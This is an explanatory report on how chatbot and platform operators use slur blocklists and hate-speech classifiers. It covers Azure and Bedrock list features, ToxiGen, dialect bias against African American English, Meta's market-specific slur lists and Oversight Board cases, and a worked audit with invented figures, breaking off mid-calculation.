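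Auditors without internal access can examine only what a product displays. AI Forensics, a European research organisation, examined Apple's automatic summaries this way. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes the biased text the organisation found on lock screens and in inboxes. Such an audit is good at finding harmful text that a filter misses but poor at finding harmless text that a filter removes, because the removed text never reaches the screen.

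Companies could also tell users which word caused a block. Several developers on Apple's forum complained of vague errors, and one asked for messages that showed what had gone wrong. If the user typed the word, naming it reveals only that this one word is on the list. Someone trying to evade the filter would learn something from this, but could learn nearly as much by deleting words until the message went through.

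## Customer-written lists in cloud services, and the classifiers that run beside them

A company that builds a chatbot on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud can write its own blocklist, so it at least knows every entry on that list, whereas users of Zo and Copilot had to guess which words those chatbots' filters blocked.

Microsoft lets customers write their own lists in two services: Azure AI Content Safety, which checks any text a customer sends it, and Azure OpenAI, which runs OpenAI's models for businesses. Amazon's equivalent is Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for AI models. Microsoft publishes the limits for its two services separately, and AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* gives the limits for Bedrock.

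| | Azure AI Content Safety | Azure OpenAI | Bedrock Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most entries | 10,000 across all lists | 10,000 in one list | 10,000 |
| Longest entry | 128 characters | 1,000 characters | three words |
| Kind of entry | terms and phrases | exact text or a pattern | exact text |

These maximums happen to equal the Chinese standard's minimum. The invented list of 1,500 base words and 10,200 entries would be slightly too long for Azure AI Content Safety or Bedrock. Azure OpenAI customers can shorten such a list by writing patterns.

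Azure OpenAI and Bedrock let customers apply a list to what users write, to what the model writes, or to both. A company can therefore let a user quote a slur when asking for advice about harassment and still stop the model from producing one.

Microsoft and AWS also supply ready-made profanity lists. Microsoft labels its list as English, so a customer with Greek users would have to write the Greek entries. Language coverage has improved more for the classifiers that run beside the lists. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), AWS promises broader language support for its classifiers.

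Customers also use these lists to block content other than hate speech. AWS suggests adding competitors' names, and *Custom Blocklists with Azure Content Safety* gives an example that blocks teenage slang. A match on a customer's list is therefore evidence of hate speech only if someone added the entry to catch hate speech.

### One answer, two verdicts

In Microsoft's instructions, the example sentence is "I want to beat you till you bleed" and the blocklist entry is "bleed". The sample result shows a match and a hate severity of 0. These can both be correct, because the sentence contains the listed word but threatens someone without attacking a group, and Azure scores violence separately from hate.

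A home-repair chatbot with the same list entry might write, "Bleed the radiators before winter." The list matches again, but the classifier should find nothing wrong. Azure AI Content Safety returns both results, and the customer's program decides whether to show the answer. The customer can also tell Azure to stop at the first match, which avoids running the classifier but leaves the program with no sign that the match was harmless.

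In Bedrock, the customer sets each entry to block or only to detect. If "bleed" is set to block, Bedrock replaces the radiator advice with a fixed message, regardless of how the classifier would have rated it. If it is set to detect, Bedrock leaves the text unchanged and reports the word it found, according to AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord*. The customer's program can then send the answer for another check.

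A classifier can also block text that a list misses. No sensible list would match "[Group] belong in a zoo", but Bedrock's hate filter might stop it, because AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines hate to include dehumanising people for their identity.

### Hate without a listed word

Sentences like the zoo example are the main reason to add a classifier, but researchers struggle to collect enough of them to train one. Many hate-speech datasets began with a keyword search, which mostly finds hate that contains the keywords.

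Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate 274,186 sentences about 13 minority groups, half from hateful prompts and half from harmless ones. They took subtly hateful examples from hate forums and Reddit, and harmless examples about the same groups from blogs and news articles. They showed GPT-3 several examples at a time, added its best new sentences to the examples and repeated the process.

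For 14,174 of the sentences, the researchers also set a classifier against GPT-3. At each step, their program ranked possible continuations by a combined score:

score = 0.5 × log P(GPT-3 writes this token) + 0.5 × log P(classifier gives the wanted verdict)

The program favoured hateful sentences that the classifier would label harmless when the prompt was hateful, and innocent sentences that the classifier would flag when the prompt was harmless.

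Overall, 98.2% of the sentences contained no slur or swear word. Among the half generated from hateful prompts, the share averaged about 97%, ranging from 93.9% for sentences about Asian people to 99.8% for those about people with mental disabilities. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured this with a public list of profanities, so they would have missed any slur not on it. Used as a filter, the list would have caught about 3% of the sentences from hateful prompts. The researchers set out to avoid slurs, so this is far below the share a list would catch in ordinary abuse.

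ToxiGen's labels are also rough. In a check of 125 prompts, people judged only 67.7% of the sentences that GPT-3 wrote from hateful prompts to be toxic. Steering GPT-3 past the classifier lowered the figure to 40.3%, because it often made the sentences milder. Some of the text that later tests on ToxiGen count as missed hate may therefore not be hateful.

Adding a trained model doesn't guarantee that a filter catches such sentences. Twitch, a live-streaming site, says its AutoMod chat filter uses machine learning. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent AutoMod more than 107,000 comments in private test channels. At its strictest setting, it caught 22% of the hateful comments overall and 7% of those from the ToxiGen dataset. When the researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of each group with a slur,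 it blocked all of them.

### Are classifiers fairer?

A classifier can in principle learn to tell friendly uses of a slur from hostile ones, but whether it does depends on its training examples.

The best-known early evidence is a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). The study found that features of African American English (AAE) correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in AAE as offensive. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the annotators.

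Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets for *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). All the classifiers flagged tweets in AAE more often than tweets in standard American English. When they compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not close. The classifiers were therefore responding to dialect as well as to any keyword, whereas a blocklist treats two tweets containing the same entry alike.

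Developers can reduce classifiers' bias against African American English (AAE). Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a toxicity classifier to rely less on signs of AAE. It wrongly flagged substantially less AAE and lost little accuracy. But Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six well-known tools and found that most were still biased against AAE in most settings.

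A biased classifier can also affect what a model writes. Hartvigsen and colleagues warn that classifiers meant to stop toxic output may start blocking most text that mentions minorities, and they cite Xu and colleagues (2021) on the risk of erasing those groups. Reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, also show bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which reward models often gave lower scores to texts close to African American English (AAE) and were 4% less accurate on them on average.

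*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of commercial services, with more than five million queries sent to five services between March and August 2024. The table compares results on ToxiGen with those on HateXplain, a collection of short, human-written posts in which the hate is usually explicit.

| Service | Harmless flagged, ToxiGen | Hateful missed, ToxiGen | Harmless flagged, HateXplain | Hateful missed, HateXplain |
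|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | about 54% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

(Hartmann and colleagues give 33.2% for OpenAI's misses on ToxiGen, but that doesn't fit the 70.3% accuracy they report on a balanced dataset, which implies about 54%.)

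All five services caught most of the explicit hate, but they also flagged at least 40% of the harmless posts alongside it. On ToxiGen, four of the five missed more than half of the hateful sentences. Google's service missed fewer but flagged 39% of the harmless ones.

Results for some groups were much worse than these averages. ToxiGen's test sentences about Jewish people included 200 hateful and 200 harmless ones, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. It must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 185 (93%) of the harmless sentences.

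The researchers swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences to isolate each name's effect on the score. Terms for gay people raised the score by an average of 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with terms for the majority group. Terms for Latino and Asian people had little effect or lowered it. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of this kind.

Two researchers also read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts. Counter-speech, which argues against hate and often quotes it, made up 6–9% of each service's errors. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% of OpenAI's errors and none of Google's. These are shares of each service's errors, so Google's 0% doesn't mean it handles reclaimed slurs well.

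The audit tested Azure Content Moderator and Amazon Comprehend, which are different products from the newer Azure AI Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrails. Its figures are a reason to test the newer filters, but they don't measure how well those filters work.

### Newer models

Sabadin and colleagues ran a word list and four trained systems on the same sentences in 11 languages. The list was the conservative level of HurtLex, with very common words removed. The harmless sentences came from *HateCheck* and its versions in other languages, and were written to resemble hate. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults.

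| System | Harmless flagged, English | Hateful missed, English | Harmless flagged, Arabic | Hateful missed, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% |

In English, the larger Qwen3Guard model missed far fewer hateful sentences than the list and wrongly flagged far fewer harmless ones. The list caught little hate, mostly through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its wrong flags. In Arabic, the same model missed most of the hate. PolyGuard caught much more of it but flagged more than two thirds of the harmless sentences.

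The Hindi results show most clearly why false positives alone are a misleading measure. HurtLex's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, but the test sentences were in the Latin alphabet, as Hindi often is online, so the list flagged nothing. It had no false positives, but it also missed all the hate speech.

A smaller Qwen3Guard model flagged 52% of the harmless reclaimed slurs in English and about 65% of the counter-speech. A list of slurs would do worse, but a community would notice little improvement if a filter still blocked half of its friendly messages.

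All three authors have ties to a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, though they tested none of its products. The study also used the guard models outside their usual purpose, which is to classify requests to chatbots.

Chance and Chang reach a similar conclusion about reclaimed slurs. They tested four moderation models and four general-purpose language models, and none reliably agreed with members of the affected communities. All eight did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Models built for moderation had no clear advantage over general ones.

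Models can wrongly flag a sentence as harmful even when it contains no slur. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), someone calls coming out to their parents both the hardest and the most freeing thing they have done. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged the sentence, but Gemma 2 9B did not.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three trained guard models with a filter called "Shutterstock", apparently based on that company's list. In one comparison between identity groups, the filter flagged 48.5% of the texts about one group and 76.8% of those about the other. Llama Guard flagged far fewer, 21.5% and 38.1%, but the ratio between the two groups' rates was slightly higher. These figures count all flagged texts, some of which may have been flagged correctly.

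### What a list still does better

Classifiers catch more hate speech than lists do, and the better ones make more use of context, but a list's decisions are easier to explain. Azure and Bedrock both report which list entry matched, so a customer can see why a text was blocked. A classifier usually returns only a category and a score. To find out which words had caused the services' mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues masked words and recorded how the scores changed, which took more than a million queries.

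A language model can explain its verdict, but the explanation may not reliably show how it reached that verdict. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions.

Lists are also quicker to correct than classifiers. An edit to an Azure list usually takes effect within five minutes. A customer who finds that a commercial classifier penalises a dialect can either raise the threshold for blocking, which lets more hate through, or wait for the supplier to retrain it. Some newer systems take their policy from the prompt, so customers can rewrite it immediately, although Chance and Chang observed that this had limited effect.

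Classifiers also cost more to run. At the 2024 prices in Hartmann and colleagues' audit, checking a million answers of 2,000 characters each would have cost about $2,000 with Amazon Comprehend and $10,000 with Google. OpenAI's service and Perspective were free, but Google is retiring Perspective, so its users have to find and test a replacement.

A list gives the same result for the same text until somebody edits the list, so its errors are easy to reproduce. Classifiers can also be consistent. When Shukla and colleagues changed the order of messages, AutoMod gave each message the same verdict, which also meant that it ignored the surrounding conversation. But a classifier's verdict can change when a harmless sentence is reworded, or when the supplier updates the model without telling customers.

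### Three ways to combine them

Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 answers, of which 100 are hateful. The list matches 40 of the hateful answers and 600 harmless ones. If the classifier runs on every answer, it flags 70 hateful answers and 1,000 harmless ones. The two overlap on 35 hateful answers and 100 harmless ones.

| Invented figures | Recall | Harmless answers blocked | Precision | Answers the classifier reads |
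|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list blocks alone | 40% | 600 | 6% | 0 |
| The list sends matches to the classifier, which decides | 35% | 100 | 26% | 640 |
| Either one blocks | 75% | 1,500 | 5% | 99,360 |

Sending only the list's matches to the classifier removes most of the wrong blocks and takes little compute, because the classifier runs on fewer than 1% of the answers. But recall is lower than with the list alone, and hate without a listed word never reaches the classifier. This arrangement suits an operator whose main problem is a list full of ambiguous words.

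Letting either the list or the classifier block text gives the highest recall but also the most wrong blocks. Bedrock works this way if a customer turns on the hate filter and sets every list entry to block. Twitch seems to do something similar, because Shukla and colleagues found signs of a blocklist that removes some messages before they reach AutoMod. They also had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. Twitch's rules allow empowering uses of such terms, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

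A second check helps more when the classifier makes different mistakes from the list. If the 600 harmless matches are mostly about radiators, a classifier will probably clear nearly all of them. If they are reclaimed slurs and the classifier flags 52% of them, as the small Qwen3Guard model did, it will still block 312.

Operators can block a few unambiguous slurs outright, send ambiguous words to the classifier, and let the classifier block answers that contain no listed words if they score very high. Bedrock makes the first two easy to arrange because each entry has its own setting. Reclaimed slurs still need a human reviewer, because both the list and the classifier often fail on them.

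## How Meta maintains its slur lists for each market

Meta uses its slur lists to moderate what people post on Facebook and Instagram, not what language models write. The lists are still relevant to generated text because Meta is one of the few companies that have published how they keep their blocklists up to date.

Meta keeps its slur lists secret, but the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals against its moderation, has questioned the company about particular words in several cases. Outsiders can therefore compare the published procedure with what happened to some entries. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations.

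### How a word gets onto a list

Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, dated August 2022, describes how words are added to the lists. Regional teams study the language used in their area, which Meta calls a market. When they propose a word, they use news articles and academic studies to examine what it means locally and how common it is on Meta's platforms. They must also collect and assess at least 50 posts or comments that contain it. Policy teams then review the evidence against Meta's rules and decide whether to add the word.

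Fifty real examples are more evidence than most blocklist builders collect for an entry, but a sample that size can easily leave out a rare innocent meaning. Meta doesn't explain how its teams choose the examples or how many of the 50 have to be insults, which matters because a team that searched only for hostile uses would find 50 for almost any word.

Once a year, operations staff and regional teams check whether each listed word is still offensive. Regional teams and the companies that review posts for Meta can suggest additions and changes at any time. Meta also asks civil society groups which words it should count as slurs.

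### Why lists belong to markets

Meta keeps a separate slur list for each market, meaning a combination of countries and languages or dialects, because a word can be a slur in one country and harmless in another that shares the language. Similar words in different languages can also differ in whether they are slurs. For example, the worst racial slur in South Africa has the same Arabic origin as a word for "non-believer" that appeared in an Indian post, which the Oversight Board told Facebook to restore.

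Meta sends each post to reviewers by language and country, and language usually takes priority. A Spanish post from Chile, Uruguay, Argentina or Paraguay goes to the queue for the Southern Cone market, but a French post from Argentina goes to a French queue.

If a post contains a slur in a different language from the rest of the text, software marks the word as belonging to another market's list and flags it as a possible violation in every market's queue. This lets someone reviewing an English post notice a Polish slur they have never seen. But the same letters may spell an ordinary word or a surname in the reviewer's own language.

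### Permitted uses

Meta lets people use a listed slur about themselves, in an explicitly positive way, or in another sense of the word. They can also discuss the slur, report on its use or condemn it. If it isn't clear from the context that one of these uses applies, reviewers lean towards treating the post as a violation.

That last rule disadvantages people whose audience already understands them. For example, friends who greet each other with a reclaimed slur seldom explain that they have reclaimed it.

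In May 2021 a Facebook user in South Africa criticised Black people who think that living among white people raises their status. The post ended with several insults, including two slurs on Facebook's list for the Sub-Saharan market. Facebook removed it, and the Oversight Board upheld the removal in its *South Africa slurs* decision. The post didn't condemn or reclaim the worse slur, which is closely tied to apartheid, and the user wrote "you", which seemed to place them outside the group. A few Board members thought the exception for self-reference should have applied.

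The user's profile picture showed a Black person. The Board noted that a profile picture may not show the account's owner, and it agreed with Facebook that collecting data on users' perceived race would raise serious privacy concerns. Reviewers therefore have to infer from the post whether the writer belongs to the group.

Facebook had good evidence for listing the worse slur, because it had consulted South African organisations about the word in 2019. Its consultation on the exception for reclaimed slurs was less balanced, with 30 of the 62 experts and organisations in the Middle East and only two in Africa.

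The exception failed in a much clearer case later that year. An Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures showing insults for effeminate men, with a caption saying it aimed to reclaim them. Meta's moderators reviewed the post five times and found a violation three times, although all of them were fluent in Arabic. Meta restored the post permanently only because an employee happened to notice the removal and asked for another review.

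The Oversight Board called the removal a clear error in its decision *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022). Meta couldn't explain the error because its moderators don't record their reasons. The moderators also worked from instructions written only in English, which the Board wanted Meta to translate.

After the Board took the case, Meta audited one of the words, removed it from the Arabic list and kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. With a single list for the whole language, Meta would have had to keep the word everywhere or remove it everywhere. The Board also asked Meta to publish how it creates, enforces and audits its lists, and the August 2022 procedure followed two months later.

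Meta still mistakenly removes posts that use slurs positively. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five such posts from 2025, which Meta restored after the Board asked about them.

| Country | Language | How the post used the slur |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | Greek | A drag queen used a slur for gay men to describe their own walk and clothes |
| Germany | Turkish | A visitor to Berlin joked about shocking other Turkish speakers, using a similar slur for themselves |
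| Ecuador | Spanish | A user greeted a friend with a reclaimed insult for poorer Indigenous and mixed-race people |
| United States | English | In a rap battle, a white rapper repeated a Black rapper's lines but replaced the racial slur with an insult for white people |
| India | Hindi | A history video named a 19th-century revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur |

The Indian user could hardly have told the story without using the man's name. In Brazil, Meta removed an image that contained no slur. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* reports that it was one of nine images about older lesbian couples, two of which contained a reclaimed slur.

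The Board chooses its cases from appeals, so these examples can't show how often Meta's reviewers make such mistakes. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to publish accuracy figures that people could compare across languages, but Meta had not shared them by June 2026.

### When the entry itself is wrong

Careful reviewers can do little to prevent wrongful removals when the list includes a term it shouldn't. After the earthquakes in Turkey in February 2023, a former MP from the ruling party shouted at Istanbul's opposition mayor that he was a "servant of the British", accusing him of working for Britain or the West. Three Turkish news organisations posted video of the confrontation, and Meta removed all three posts because the phrase was on its slur list for Turkey.

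In *Political dispute ahead of Turkish elections* (2023), the Oversight Board found that a phrase on Meta's slur list was political criticism and didn't attack anyone for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Meta had reviewed one of the posts containing the phrase five times before removing it, and four of those reviews found a violation. Extra reviews protect against one careless moderator, but here every reviewer was applying the same bad entry.

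Meta's yearly audit caught the error, and the company removed the phrase from the list in April. By then two of the news organisations had served restrictions on their accounts. One couldn't post for 24 hours, and the other couldn't stream live video for three days.

Even if the phrase had been a real slur, the exception for reporting wouldn't have covered the posts, because their neutral captions gave less context than Meta required. News organisations often write neutral captions on purpose.

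The Oversight Board asked Meta to speed up its slur list audits in countries with approaching elections. Meta audited its lists in 22 countries that voted in 2024, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

A word can also become less hateful after Meta lists it. In January 2024 Meta added a word for bewildered people to its lists for Swahili markets, because Kenyans had used it during the 2022 elections to insult Kikuyu voters. In early 2025 a Facebook user applied it to supporters of a Kikuyu politician. Software removed the comment and put a strike on the user's account, and a moderator rejected the appeal.

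In its December 2025 decision *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the Oversight Board found that the word no longer met Meta's definition of a slur and arguably hadn't even when Meta listed it. Many Kenyans now used it for anyone who follows a politician blindly. A Kenyan government commission had called the word hurtful and dehumanising but had left it out of its own hate-speech lexicon.

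Meta removed the word in July 2025, a month after the Board began asking about it. The word had been on the list for 18 months, long enough for at least one yearly audit. Either no audit covered the Swahili lists in that time, or the auditors left the word in place.

The Board also wanted Meta to let users correct their own posts. In its reply, *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025), Meta pointed to a short course that lets people erase a first strike. The course helps someone who broke a rule by accident, but it does little for a user whose only mistake was writing a word that Meta had wrongly listed.

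A Polish case shows the opposite problem, a word missing from the list. Before the European elections of June 2024, the far-right alliance Confederation posted a meme about immigration that used an old Polish word for a Black person. Ten users reported the meme, but Meta left it up. The company had decided in 2023 not to list the word because it was historically neutral and resembled other words, so listing it could have led to wrongful removals.

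In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* decision (2025), most members disagreed and told Meta to remove the post. They cited Polish dictionaries, official language guidance from 2020 and campaigns by Black Poles, and gave particular weight to how the word sounds to the people it describes. A minority thought that the word might be offensive but that nobody had shown it inherently creates "an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", as Meta's definition requires.

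The Board also recommended adding the word to the Polish list. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta instead classed it as a "proxy term", a word people often use to stand for a protected group. An attack on people described by the word now breaks the rules, but the word alone doesn't. This approach is less likely to block harmless posts, including ones that quote old books. But it doesn't cover the insult in the word itself, which was the majority's main objection.

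### What changed in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct but left the rule on slurs as it was. The new policy allows insulting language in discussions of subjects such as immigration, homosexuality and transgender rights, according to the digital rights group EFF. The Intercept's Sam Biddle, quoted in Pixel Envy's *New Rules Allow More Slurs on Meta Platforms*, reported that leaked training materials allowed "a wide array of derogatory remarks" about ethnic groups and sexual orientations. People can therefore post more abuse that contains no listed word, so the lists account for more of what the policy still prohibits.

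Meta changed its enforcement more than its slur rule. In the Kenyan case, it told the Oversight Board that it now treats hateful conduct as a less severe violation and relies more on users to report it. It still searches for such posts and removes them automatically in countries in crisis and in Kenya, where it plans to continue until after the 2027 elections. Elsewhere, a listed slur may stay up until somebody complains, and the ten complaints about the Polish meme show that complaints may not be enough to get a slur removed.

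The published procedure is still broadly accurate, but Meta has not revised the page since August 2022 and parts of it are out of date. The page defines a slur as an inherently offensive word that people use as an insult, a definition Meta replaced in May 2023 with the stricter one about exclusion and intimidation.

The timing of Meta's yearly audit varies with its local language staff and competing priorities, according to the company's *Videos Criticizing a Turkish Government Official’s Response to the Turkey Earthquake* (2023). Meta also holds extra audits around elections and during crises, according to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024).

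The largest change is to outside consultation, which the Board requested in the Polish case. Meta agreed to show its Trusted Partners any proposed changes before finalising a list. These partners are outside organisations that report harmful posts and advise the company. There were more than 400 of them in 113 countries as of January 2023, when Meta last updated *Bringing local context to our global standards*.

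By the end of 2025, Meta had asked partners in high-risk countries which words to add and planned to consult them later about disputed words. The planned consultation matters more for cases like the Turkish and Kenyan ones, where the word was already on the list. Partners also need replies from Meta, and in Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), one complained that the company often never answered reports or took as long as five months.

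### What chatbot operators could copy

Much of this procedure would work for a blocklist that filters generated text. Each region's list should be the responsibility of someone who knows the region, which might have kept American concerns out of Apple's Danish filter. Each entry should include examples of real use, the reason for listing it and the date of its next review. The Kenyan word's meaning broadened within a few years, so yearly reviews seem reasonable, or earlier if an election is coming.

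Reviewers also have to be willing to delete entries. Meta removed the Turkish phrase and the Kenyan word completely, and removed one Arabic word from one of two lists.

Collecting the examples would be harder for a chatbot's operator. Meta can search a huge number of posts, while a well-trained model may not write a particular slur 50 times in a year. The operator could study public posts to learn what the word means, but would still have to check which of the model's answers the blocklist entry blocks.

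The exception for self-reference doesn't transfer directly to a model, which has no ethnicity or sexual orientation and so can't reclaim a slur by using it about itself. But the person asking may well belong to the group the slur targets. The Greek drag queen might want a chatbot to translate the interview into English, and a translation without the slur would misquote them. Someone else might ask for help with a poem and then post it on Instagram, where Meta's reviewers would judge the words as the user's own.

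The operator usually can't confirm who is asking, and the people Facebook consulted thought the company shouldn't guess users' identities. The operator could instead check the text, letting the model keep a slur that is already in the user's material but not introduce one. Meta similarly uses its translation lists to flag only insults in the translation that are missing from the source. Checking the text this way would work for the interview and most editing, but it would also let someone paste in a racist rant and ask for better grammar.

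Meta's rule for unclear cases is easier to defend when the user didn't ask for the word, since the software can generate the text again. If the slur comes from a user's own poem, blocking it does the same harm as removing a post.

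## A worked audit of a 10,000-entry list for errors and dialect bias

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for American users and checks every answer against an English blocklist of 10,000 entries. The software matches whole words, and any match gives the user a refusal. After some complaints, the company wants to know which entries block acceptable text, how much hate speech the list misses, and whether users who want answers in African American English (AAE) get more than their share of the refusals. The company, its list and all figures about them are invented, but the studies named in this section are real.

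### What dialect fairness means for a chatbot

A chatbot can't suffer discrimination, so if blocking its answer is unfair, it is unfair to a person. Who that person is depends on how African American English (AAE) came to be in the answer.

| How AAE enters the answer | Example | Who loses if the list blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for it | dialogue for a play set in Atlanta | the playwright and the audience |
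| The chatbot edits the user's writing | a shorter version of a wedding speech | the user, who gets no help or gets someone else's wording |
| The chatbot translates into AAE | a Spanish message, put into the reader's own dialect | the sender and the reader |
| The chatbot quotes someone | a witness's words at a trial | the reader, and the witness whose words disappear |

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans. They tended to prefer mainstream English for email and other formal uses, were more open to AAE in casual settings, and generally wanted to choose for themselves. To measure fairness, it is therefore better to compare how often the list blocks acceptable AAE that somebody wanted with how often it blocks acceptable mainstream English on the same subjects. The amount of AAE a chatbot writes is a poor measure because not every AAE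 speaker wants a chatbot to write it.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, use a similar measure for texts about different groups of people:

speech suppression = false-positive rate for the group ÷ false-positive rate for all texts

A value above 1 means the filter wrongly blocks the group's texts more often than usual. Across five moderation services, the study found values above 1 for seven of nine identity groups, all except straight people and Christians.

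The company also has to check whether the list protects some groups better than others, because a filter that blocked nothing would pass a test for over-blocking. In the Twitch audit by Shukla and colleagues, the strictest filter caught only 12.3% of hateful messages about race, ethnicity or religion, compared with 22% of hateful messages overall.

Blocks can also be invisible to users. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that five of six language models favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over the AAE version, "Imma stay in my room", as a continuation of "But I ain't doing no dishes". A chatbot that regenerates its reply after a blocklist match may likewise return a standardised version of the user's speech without a refusal. An auditor of such a system would need to save the first draft as well as the answer the user saw.

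### Finding the entries that cause the errors

In one month the invented chatbot writes 10 million answers and the list blocks 6,000 of them. The software saves each blocked answer with the user's request and the entry that matched. The company then ranks the entries by number of matches.

Before anyone judges the blocks, the company writes down what it will allow: quotation for teaching or reporting, criticism of hate, and reclaimed slurs that are in the user's own text or that the user asked for in dialogue. People who speak the relevant dialect then judge 50 matches from each of the five most frequently triggered entries, and 200 drawn at random from the rest. AAE speakers, for example, judge the slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The judges see the request as well as the answer, because the answer alone may not show who is speaking.

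| Entry (invented figures) | Answers blocked | Judged | Wrong | Estimated wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A garden tool, also a sexist insult | 1,800 | 50 | 48 | 1,728 |
| A racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed | 1,200 | 50 | 40 | 960 |
| A female dog, also a misogynistic insult | 900 | 50 | 35 | 630 |
| A narrow gap, also a slur for East Asian people | 500 | 50 | 45 | 450 |
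| An ethnic slur with no other meaning | 400 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The other 595 entries that matched | 1,200 | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| The 9,400 entries that never matched | 0 | – | – | 0 |

About 4,008 of the 6,000 blocks are wrong, which gives a precision of 33%. Just four of the 10,000 entries account for 94% of the wrong blocks: the garden tool, the two insults with innocent or reclaimed uses, and the narrow gap.

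The number of wrong blocks an entry causes is its number of matches multiplied by the share that are wrong, and some words are thousands of times more common than others. An obsolete insult that is also the name of a fish might be wrong every time, but if it comes up twice a month, it causes only two errors a month. An insult that is also the name of a garden tool comes up whenever someone asks about weeding. Reviewing the list alphabetically would take months and might not reach the garden tool until the end, while ranking entries by their number of matches puts it at the top on the first day.

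The ethnic slur had no errors in 50 judgements, but that doesn't prove it has none. If a share *p* of its matches were wrong, the chance of drawing 50 correct ones in a row would be:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that no more than about 6% of the slur's blocks, or 23 of the 400, are wrong. Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 judgements without an error. The same arithmetic applies to the 50 examples Meta collects before listing a slur, even if its staff pick them at random.

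Costa-jussà and colleagues also had their judges record whether a word was offensive in any sentence or only in the sentence at hand, which would help here. An entry in the second category is a candidate for rechecking even if its error rate is currently low, because next month's users may ask about different things.

### Estimating what the list misses

The list blocked about 1,992 hateful answers. To calculate recall, the company also needs to know how many of the 9,994,000 answers that got through were hateful.

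Suppose judges read a random 10,000 of those and find no hate. Dividing three by 10,000 gives an upper limit of 0.03%, or about 3,000 missed answers. Even after 10,000 judgements, recall could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

If the list missed 1,328 hateful answers, its recall would be 60%, and about one in 7,500 unblocked answers would be hateful. To estimate the number missed to within about 20%, judges would have to find roughly 100 of them, which means reading about 750,000 unblocked answers. Estimating precision to within five percentage points takes only about 340 judgements, because a third of the blocked answers are hateful.

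The company can save effort by looking where hate is more likely. It runs a classifier on the unblocked answers and sets aside the 20,000 with the highest scores. Judges read a random 2,000 of these and find 100 hateful ones, so the whole set probably contains about 1,000. They also read 10,000 of the remaining answers and find none, but the ones they didn't read could still include up to about 3,000 hateful answers. Recall is therefore between about 33% and 67%. The range is wide, but after 12,000 judgements the company can be fairly sure that the list misses about a third of the hate or more.

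The judges still have to read the low-scoring answers. Otherwise, the audit would count only hate that the classifier recognises, and the list would look better than it is.

### Comparing two dialects

Ordinary traffic contains too little AAE for a good comparison, so the company has the chatbot write test answers in AAE and in mainstream American English. Speakers of each variety remove anything unacceptable or unnatural, leaving 5,000 answers in each set. The list blocks 150 of the AAE answers and 50 of the mainstream ones. All 200 blocks are errors, because the speakers had already removed the unacceptable answers.

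The false-positive rates are 3% and 1%, a difference of two percentage points. A 95% interval for the difference is:

0.03 − 0.01 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 5,000 + 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 5,000)

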